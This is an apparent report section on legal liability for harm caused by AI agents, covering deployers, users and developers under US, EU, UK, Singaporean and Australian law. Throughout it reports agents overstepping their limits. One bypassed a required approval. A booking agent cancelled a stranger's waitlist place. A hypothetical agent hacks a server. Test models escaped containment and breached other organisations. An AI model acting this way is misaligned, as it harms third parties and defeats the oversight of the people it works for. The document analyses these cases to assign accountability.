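The evidence on approval prompts doesn't count against precautions like these, because making a backup or setting a spending limit takes attention once, before the agent starts, whereas prompts require it all day. Dhanorkar found that developers already supervise partly in advance, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent. It is therefore much easier to defend holding users responsible for how they set up an agent than for every action it takes.

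Setting up an agent safely can still be difficult. One protection is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new thing the agent should do. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison wanted to find a practical way to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If an experienced programmer is still looking for one, it would be unreasonable to expect every user to have found it.

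### Consumers, professionals and large organisations

With ordinary care, a consumer can choose which tasks to hand over, keep copies of important files, set a spending limit if the product offers one, and check a basket before paying. But most consumers lack the specialist knowledge to read shell commands or work out what a token can do, and would be guessing. The client who typed "clear out my old files" could have been asked to approve a plain-language list of files, but might not have recognised another company's records on it.

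Professionals can check work in their own field. An accountant should notice that an agent has put an expense in the wrong year, and a lawyer should notice an invented case. Checking is a fair duty if they have time for it, but an employer who expects an agent to double somebody's output may not be allowing that time. Even in their own field, the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 43% of silent defects in short pieces of code. Outside their field, professionals are little better able than consumers to supervise an agent. An accountant may have no idea how a filing agent decides what to delete.

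Large organisations can do much more. They can test an agent on copies of their data, keep it away from live systems, limit its access credentials and pay specialists to watch for problems. They can also choose settings for all their staff, so that individuals don't have to. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic.

Many organisations with these abilities don't use them. ICAEW cites a survey in which 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared, and a Deloitte report in which only 21% of companies had mature policies for governing them. Even at Amazon, which sells cloud computing to other companies, a coding agent called Kiro disrupted a cost-tracking system for 13 hours in December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported. Amazon replied that the cause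 was a "misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. If so, Amazon was responsible for the setup, the part of supervision that a large organisation can best control.

An organisation can also create a crumple zone by having an employee approve an agent's actions all day. That employee's job is much like Vasquez's, and they will probably do it about as well as Anthropic's testers did. The employer decides how many agents each person watches, how long shifts last and whether a second person checks dangerous steps.

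## When is the deployer or the user liable?

If an employer gives one person too many agents to watch and something goes wrong, blaming the agents is unlikely to work in court, because only a legal person can be liable, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises. Courts therefore have to attribute what an agent does to one or more legal persons, as an article in Solicitors Journal explains, but it is hard to decide which.

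### "The AI did it"

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its website correctly stated. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, so Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

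Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

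*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Moffatt decision on deployers' responsibility for automated agents. The decision is fairly weak authority because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer relying on the airline's own website, whereas the company that lost its records had never dealt with the accounting firm.

California has put a similar rule into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants that built, adapted or used an AI system can't blame the system for the harm, PYMNTS reports. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to somebody else's fault. If the accounting firm were in California, it couldn't argue in its defence that the agent deleted the files autonomously, but it could argue that a careful firm would have given the agent the same access. The statute doesn't give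 the other company any new claim. Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers, who have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also rejects the excuse. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson promised in September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. The PocketOS case doesn't fit that description very well, because the agent broke its written rules, but Brinsa points out that it never exceeded the access it had.

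In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer was going to do. His position indicates how the FTC may approach the next incident, but no statute or court ruling backs it yet.

Even when an act is attributed to a company, many claims also depend on what the company knew or intended. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades should be undone because B2C2 had known they were a mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable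 trader would have seen the price as an error.

B2C2's program followed fixed rules. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened, questions whether the majority's approach would suit an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered. Under that approach, a company could deny knowing about almost anything such an agent did. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but makes it harder for businesses to predict which contracts will stand.

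### The deployer's own carelessness

The other company's most direct claim is that the accounting firm was negligent in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent. The firm has a decent defense of its choice, because the builder hid the complaints about shared folders. A firm that asked sensible questions and got misleading answers was not obviously careless, though it would have been wise to test the agent on copies of the files first.

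The firm's setup of the agent is harder to defend. The Singapore group generally agreed that a party fails to take reasonable care if it puts too few safeguards on the things it controls, and the firm controlled which folders the agent could open. Telling the agent to leave other people's files alone might not have been enough. A member of the group described an agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix it had written. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. A deployer will have trouble showing that it took reasonable care if it relied on an instruction when it could have withdrawn a permission.

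It is less clear how closely the firm had to watch the agent. The group accepted that human review of every step is hard to sustain, and considered a graduated system in which people monitor routine tasks and approve significant ones. Permanently deleting files from a shared folder is surely a significant task.

A firm may be liable in negligence even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly what its agent did, because the law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact manner. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it could certainly have expected the agent to lose people money. Negligence law is therefore more flexible than scholars imply when they call existing liability rules inadequate because AI is opaque and unpredictable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for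 AI Agents*, notes that many scholars hold this view and describes it as "technological exceptionalism".

Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, now that there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things. This is persuasive for deletion, because after the news coverage of PocketOS in April 2026, a business that lets an agent delete files should foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. The argument is less persuasive for kinds of harm that no agent has caused before.

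A bigger obstacle is showing that the firm owed the other company a duty. Common-law courts are reluctant to let strangers claim for purely financial losses, and it is unsettled whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The Singapore group was similarly concerned that a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the world at large. The shared folder strengthens the other company's case, because the firm knew, or could easily have found out, that other businesses kept their files there, so those at risk from its agent were a small and identifiable group.

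The other company would also need evidence, most of which is on the firm's and the builder's computers. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. Fault is harder to infer from a deletion, which may have an innocent explanation, but a court might reasonably ask the firm to provide one.

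Even a successful claim might not recover the full $200,000. The other company kept no backup, and many legal systems reduce damages when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the loss. If a court held that company a quarter responsible, the award would fall to $150,000.

### Is an agent like an employee?

If a clerk at the firm had carelessly deleted the records, the firm would normally be vicariously liable, however well it had chosen and supervised the clerk. When an agent does the clerk's job, the other company has to prove that the firm itself was careless. The best argument for treating agents like employees is that automation has made the victim's case harder, even though the work is the same and the firm still profits from it.

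The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's objection is that software can't commit a wrong. A court could get round this by asking whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. But agents make some mistakes that no clerk would make and avoid others that clerks make every day, so the human standard would often be a poor guide.

A deployer also has less control over an agent than an employer has over a clerk. An employer can train a clerk, discipline them or change how they work, whereas the accounting firm can restrict its agent's access but can't retrain the model. Agency law assumes that authority passes cleanly from the person who delegates to the one who acts. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that this assumption fits poorly when a developer can steer the agent. An agent that also follows its developer's hidden instructions is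 more like a temporary worker who still takes orders from the staffing company.

The limits of an agent's job are also unclear. Employers are usually not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing a private purpose. An agent has no private purposes, so a court could treat everything it does as part of its job, which would make the firm liable for the deletion. A court could instead decide that anything outside the agent's instructions is outside its job, which would excuse the firm in many of the cases where an agent does something unexpected.

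Some commentators prefer to compare agents to animals, according to Solicitors Journal. In common-law countries, the keeper of a domestic animal is typically liable only if they were at fault or knew the animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless. A filing agent confined to one folder would be like a dog, and an agent with access to everything would be more like a tiger. The comparison is useful because a keeper can be liable without the animal having committed a legal wrong. However, it doesn't account for the developer, since animals have no designer.

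### Duties set by statute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers, mainly those using "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Under Article 26, these deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

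These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (*National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Some of the Act's transparency duties already apply, and regulators can fine companies that fail to label certain AI-generated content.

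None of this helps the company that lost its records very much. An agent that tidies an accounting firm's paperwork is probably not high-risk, so Article 26 wouldn't cover it even after December 2027. When the Article does apply, a deployer that breaks it may be fined, but the money goes to the authorities, not the victim. The Act contains no right to compensation, although national courts may treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. The logs could be the most useful part for victims, because they may show what the agent did.

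Older statutes sometimes reach further because they apply whatever technology a company uses. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from loss, misuse and unauthorised access. If the deleted files included people's tax details, such a duty would already apply to the firm. Mallesons, another Australian law firm, expects in *Agentic AI* that organisations will be liable for their agents in many cases, on grounds that include consumer protection, contract, privacy and negligence.

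### *Mobley v. Workday*

A statute can also make a vendor liable alongside the deployer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither.

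In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" here is a legal term for someone to whom another person delegates a task, and it refers to the company, not its software. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and putting others forward. On this reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent, even if a recruiter used the program to sort applicants.

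In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim, for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

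More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters decided whom to reject. It also argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI features scored them. People who joined reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

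Workday may be right about the evidence, but rejected applicants would struggle to supply it because they can't see which features an employer switched on. If the court breaks up the group, each applicant would have to find this out separately, at a cost few could justify. The employers remain liable under the discrimination statutes either way, and the agent theory adds a defendant with more money and better records.

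Mobley's argument probably wouldn't help the company in the accounting example, because it depends on statutes that specifically mention an employer's agents, and no similar statute covers deleted files. The company could still argue by analogy that a builder which runs the whole filing service has taken over the firm's work and should also take on the firm's duties. That would be a new argument, though, and a court might prefer to ask whether the builder was itself negligent.

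### The fitness class

The deployers in these cases were businesses, but an individual user has fewer resources and often doesn't know what the agent is about to do. In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported a case that tests how much the law can expect of such a user. The Next Web describes the case in *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was tired of booking gym classes and got an agent to do it. He was using OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that, as a test, it had already cancelled the place of the first person on the list, so he was now third. He told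 it to reverse this, but it couldn't. Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software provider about the flaw.

Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Andrew had asked for the cancellation, because there was no legitimate way to move him up the list. But the ABC reported that the cancellation came before he asked to be moved up. The order also matters in law, because a user who asks for something that can only be done by disadvantaging someone else should expect to answer for it. By the ABC's account, Andrew had asked only for a gym class, and few people would expect that to end with a stranger losing their place.

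He had some warning if he knew that the agent was already booking beyond the gym's limit, because that gave him some reason to think it would ignore other limits. A court might also expect more of him, because of his job, than of somebody who had never used an agent. If he had told the agent to carry on after he learned of the cancellation, and it had removed the next person, he could no longer have said that he didn't foresee it.

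Official advice gives some idea of what reasonable care might involve. In response to the case, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access (ASD, 2026). It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what the agent does, particularly when other people may be affected. The advice about access is sensible, but the advice to choose low-risk tasks wouldn't have helped here, because booking a gym class is already low-risk. Evidence from programmers also suggests that constant monitoring would fail quite often.

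The journalist Graham Barlow takes an easier precaution. He ends every request by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This takes a few seconds, so a court might one day expect it, but it works only if the agent obeys.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the possible defendants include the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. The person who lost their place is unlikely to sue, because nobody appears to have told them what happened and a spot on a waiting list is worth very little.

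The client in the accounting example is in a stronger position than Andrew because the client had no warning, no special knowledge and no way to see which folders the agent could open. "Clear out my old files" is a natural request to a filing assistant. A negligence claim against the client would probably fail, so the client's main risk is the indemnity.

### Crimes that require intent

If Andrew had broken into the booking system himself, he might have committed a crime. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code applies to a person who intentionally causes access to restricted data, or a change to that data, knowing that the access or change is unauthorised, according to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*.

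It's hard to identify anyone in this case who meets the whole test. Andrew didn't intend the cancellation when it happened, and the developers of OpenClaw and Claude presumably knew nothing about the gym. The agent wrote a message describing the flaw it had used, which looks like knowledge, but it isn't a person and can't commit an offence. Sparke Helmore reach the same conclusion about more serious incidents in July 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. If a model acts on its own, prosecutors may struggle to prove that any human intended the result.

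The United States may have a similar gap. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that consumer protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws "may not be so broad".

Some people will try to exploit this, for example by telling an agent to get them into a sold-out concert "whatever it takes" and deliberately not asking how. Courts can infer intent from an instruction like that, and many legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth much like knowing it. Legislators could also create offences based on recklessness, which already exist in other areas. Rafaela Vasquez, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment, although nobody suggested that she meant to hurt anyone. But an offence broad enough to cover every user whose agent misbehaves would also cover people like Andrew, who did little more than ask for a gym class.

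A failed prosecution wouldn't prevent a civil claim, since negligence doesn't require intent. In the accounting example, neither the client nor the firm seems to have committed a crime, but the firm could still owe the full $200,000.

### What Singapore's lawyers agreed on

Three months before the ABC's report, the Singapore group had published a similar story. Alice, an invented user, asks her personal assistant agent to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The agent needs her details from a document that a cloud company stores, but the service is down for maintenance. Since Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, the agent hacks into the cloud company's servers. This disrupts the company's business and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity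 theft.

The group had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Most thought contract and negligence could deal with many cases. They also agreed that claimants would have serious practical difficulty proving what went wrong, and that contracts generally can't protect third parties. They warned that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the burden falls on the user.

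For Alice, they suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She seems to have met it, because she wrote a precaution into her instructions and the agent disregarded it. The group doubted whether the law should also expect her to watch the agent constantly. They accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care and the hack could still have happened. Beyond that, they disagreed:

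| Question | One view | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone have foreseen the harm? | Hacking a server is an extreme step for a booking assistant, so the loss may be too remote | Everyone knows that agents act unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk |
| Are agents unusually hard to bring evidence about? | No, courts already handle complex evidence and shared fault | Yes, it may be almost impossible for a claimant to show what went wrong |
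| Who should do most to prevent harm? | Deployers have a specific use in mind and should add safeguards for it | Model developers have the most control over how the model behaves |
| Should liability be strict? | Yes, because victims would not have to trace the fault | No, because careful companies would be treated like careless ones, and users might take less care |

The view that everyone accepts the risk of an agent's unpredictability is too broad if it includes users. It would make Alice liable for practically anything her agent did, even though she took every reasonable precaution. The view is easier to accept for a company that sells the agent to the public and chose to give it a web browser.

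The disagreement about prevention affects who is responsible in the accounting example. If responsibility depends on closeness to the use, it falls mainly on the firm, which could have known about the shared folder when the model developer could not. On the opposing view, the developer should at least have trained its model to check before deleting anything and warned the builder and the firm if that training was unreliable.

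## When is the developer liable?

The accounting firm's agent had two developers. The builder is fairly easy to sue because it sold the agent after hearing complaints that the agent strayed into shared folders. The company that trained the model is much harder to sue, because it had never heard of the firm and its model did something nobody had asked for. The company that lost its records could sue either developer for negligence, or try a claim under the rules on defective products.

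### Duty, breach, causation and foreseeability

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. The builder designed a product that deletes files, so it should have considered the owners of nearby files. The model developer sold a general-purpose model that people use for everything from poetry to tax advice, so a court may hesitate to say it owed a duty to everyone those people might affect. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

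The company must also show that the developer was careless. An unexpected act by the agent doesn't prove this, because even a well-made agent makes mistakes. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that it may be unclear whether harm came from substandard development or from the imperfections of an otherwise good system.

American courts sometimes assess negligence with a test named after Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the developer $20,000 a year to have an AI agent ask for confirmation before every deletion. If the developer should expect a one-in-five chance each year of a $200,000 loss without this step, P × L is $40,000 and leaving it out is negligent. If the chance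 is one in 100, P × L is only $2,000 and leaving it out looks reasonable.

That probability is very hard to estimate for something no agent has done before. The complaints gave the builder a reason to expect more deletions, but the model developer had received no complaints. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants would have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, so there may be no accepted standard for judging a developer's conduct.

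Causation is even harder to prove. If the model developer skipped a test for destructive actions, the company has to show that the test would have revealed this fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. A model can respond differently to the same request, so running the task again might not reproduce the deletion. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. If proper testing had a 40% chance of preventing the deletion, the developer would pay 40% of $200,000, or $80,000. Under the usual rule it would pay nothing, because the company has to show that proper testing would probably have prevented the loss.

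The type of harm also has to be foreseeable. A filing agent deleting the wrong files is clearly foreseeable, but a booking agent cancelling a stranger's place at the gym might not be. Developers' safety reports could help victims, since a company that has published tests in which its models took improper actions can't easily claim that the next such action was unforeseeable. This also gives companies a reason to publish less.

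California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the victim still has to prove every one of these elements.

### What counts as a defect in an agent?

Product liability depends more on the product than on its maker's conduct, so it should suit a victim who can't find out how a developer trained its model. But it applies only if the agent counts as a product. American courts developed these rules mostly for physical goods and have often refused to treat information and services as products.

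If an agent qualifies as a product, the victim has to say what was wrong with it. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that isn't part of the design, such as a crack in a single bottle, and the maker is strictly liable for it. Herbosch explains that AI rarely has this kind of defect, because most bad outputs come from training rather than from a faulty part. Courts would usually treat bad outputs as design defects, which they often judge by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. That test is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

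To prove a design defect, a claimant usually describes a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. This is easy enough against the builder, whose agent could have listed the files and waited for approval, or moved them to a recoverable folder for a month. It is harder against the model developer, because the safer design would be a differently trained model. The claimant would need expert witnesses to show that the other training would have prevented this deletion without making the model much worse at other tasks.

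Failure to warn is often a more practical claim. The builder probably told customers that AI makes mistakes, but an accounting firm can't act on a warning that general. A useful warning would have been that the agent sometimes deletes files from any folder it can open, so customers should restrict its access. Herbosch accepts that the risks of complex systems are difficult to convey fully. That is a fair excuse for not mentioning an unknown fault, but it doesn't justify leaving out one that customers have already reported.

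A warning to customers protects other people only if the customers act on it. If the builder had warned the firm and the firm had ignored it, the builder would have a much better defence, and the other company might be left with a claim only against the firm, which has just $30,000.

Even if the company proved a defect, it might not recover the $200,000, because it would again have to persuade a court that the harm to its records was property damage and not a purely financial loss.

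### How American courts have ruled

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers had sued after a man released by a court allegedly murdered her son a few days later. The appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and guidance and was not sold commercially. Under that reasoning, a paid agent that deletes files might still count as a product.

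*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was more encouraging for victims. Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also allowed claims against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, which is roughly what a model developer does when someone else builds the agent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling decided only that the claims could proceed.

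The distinction between design and ideas could matter less for agents. A company can argue that a chatbot's conversation is speech, but it's hard to describe deleting a storage folder that way.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash involving its Autopilot system, and the driver two-thirds responsible. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and the car hit two people standing beside the road, killing one. The jury had heard claims about both the design and the warnings. Tesla owed about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and said it would appeal. The jury held the developer liable even though the user was careless and the victims had no relationship with the company. The verdict may not carry over to other AI agents, however, because there was no doubt that a car is a product or that the law covers deaths.

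Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance. These cases may settle more of the law on chatbots than on agents. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems as covered. The directive exempts free and open-source software if its makers supply it non-commercially. That might exclude OpenClaw, the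 free program that booked the gym class, but not the commercial model it ran on.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. In the accounting example, this clearly includes the builder, and it would also include the firm if the firm offered the agent to clients under its own brand. The model developer is liable as the maker of a component if a defect in its model made the agent defective. A victim can claim the full amount from any of these companies, which then have to divide the cost among themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

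Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim, and only for certain losses.

| What the agent does | Could the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off a heating system and makes a tenant ill | Yes | Personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes | Data that nobody uses for work |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No | Data used for professional purposes |
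| Deletes another company's records | No | The victim is a company, and the data are professional |
| Commits its user to an unwanted sponsorship | No | Money lost without injury, property damage or lost data |

The last three rows cover much of what agents do today. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that businesses selling agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers a laptop used for both work and family life, but it appears not to cover files with the same mixed use.

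### Easier proof, and no contracting out

If the client is a private individual in the EU who loses family photographs, they have to prove that the agent was defective, that the photographs are gone and that the defect caused the loss. An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts also consider the agent's instructions, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and its interaction with other products.

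The client may know very little about the agent, so the directive makes the claim easier to prove. Once the client has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant records, such as the agent's logs. If the builder doesn't disclose them, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

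Another presumption seems well suited to AI. If the client faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity, the client need only show that the defect or link is likely. The builder, which has the logs and the engineers, can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they are due to software within its control, including bad updates and missing safety updates. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence when an agent behaves in an unprecedented way. It shouldn't work when an agent deletes the wrong file, because a developer can discover that the agent tends to delete the wrong things, even if it can't predict which file.

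A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the victim's compensation. If the client's careless instruction led the agent to delete a neighbour's photographs, the neighbour could still claim the full amount from the builder. A court may reduce the award only if the neighbour, or someone the neighbour is responsible for, was at fault.

Companies can't use a contract to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so the builder's $100 cap wouldn't apply to the client's claim. The ban doesn't clearly cover an indemnity, though. If the neighbour recovered $5,000 from the builder and the client's terms required the client to reimburse the builder, the neighbour would already have been paid in full, and the client would have to rely on the separate rules against unfair consumer terms to avoid paying.

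### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Herbosch describes its central idea, a presumption of causality. A victim who had shown harm and fault by a developer or user would not have had to prove that the fault caused the harm. The proposal also covered businesses as victims, so it could have helped the company that lost its records.

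The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 about bringing it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has taken much the same position.

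Kokalari's argument works better for prevention than for compensation, because the AI Act gives victims no claim for damages. Victims can still sue under national negligence law, but negligence can be hard to prove.

### The English approach

English law has no equivalent of the new directive for pure software. In its July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that ordinary contract and negligence law can cope with AI, and that when nobody is at fault, the person harmed usually bears the loss. An English client whose photographs disappeared would therefore have to prove that somebody was careless. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to review whether software should count as a product.

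The Taskforce expects that courts are likely to hold the maker of a narrowly targeted application liable for foreseeable harm. They are usually unlikely to hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. In the accounting example, that probably means the builder could be liable but the model developer could not.

It also distinguishes between misuse by others and an agent acting on its own. If a criminal uses an agent to empty somebody's bank account, the developer is probably not liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. Slaughter and May explain that if the agent empties the account while trying to pay a gas bill, the developer or deployer could be liable if the harm was foreseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises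 the Taskforce's view that a developer becomes more likely to be liable as its system does more without human input. This makes sense because the outcome then depends more on how the developer built the system and less on the user's decisions.

The usual "but for" test of causation can fail when several careless parties contribute to one loss and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't then ask whether each party "materially contributed to the damage". This could greatly help a victim with claims against a long chain of developers and deployers, though the victim would still have to prove that each of them was careless.

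The Taskforce also said that some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by its AI even if it chose the AI carefully, so the hospital, rather than the patient, has to find out who was at fault. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer.

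Software updates may matter in England too. The Taskforce suggested that updates could support a duty of care on the developer of an application, which A&O Shearman found surprising. A company that can update an agent every week can still change it after release, unlike one that sold a program on a disc.

The statement doesn't bind any court, and judges have decided very few AI cases. But courts will probably take the statement seriously because Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge, chaired the group that produced it.

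### When a model under test causes the harm

In most disputes, developers can point to a deployer who chose the permissions or a user who gave the instruction. They couldn't do so for the breaches in the summer of 2026, because AI companies were testing the models themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. OpenAI called its breach of Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

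No customer had given these models a task, set their permissions or accepted an indemnity clause. Each company was both developer and deployer, so it kept any responsibility that its terms would normally pass to users.

A negligence claim is stronger here than against the developer of an ordinary agent, because the companies chose what to test, built the containment and could decide when to stop. A company that tests whether a model can break into computers has clearly considered that it might. But an escape doesn't by itself prove that the company was careless about containment, and the victim would need the company's records to find out. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports.

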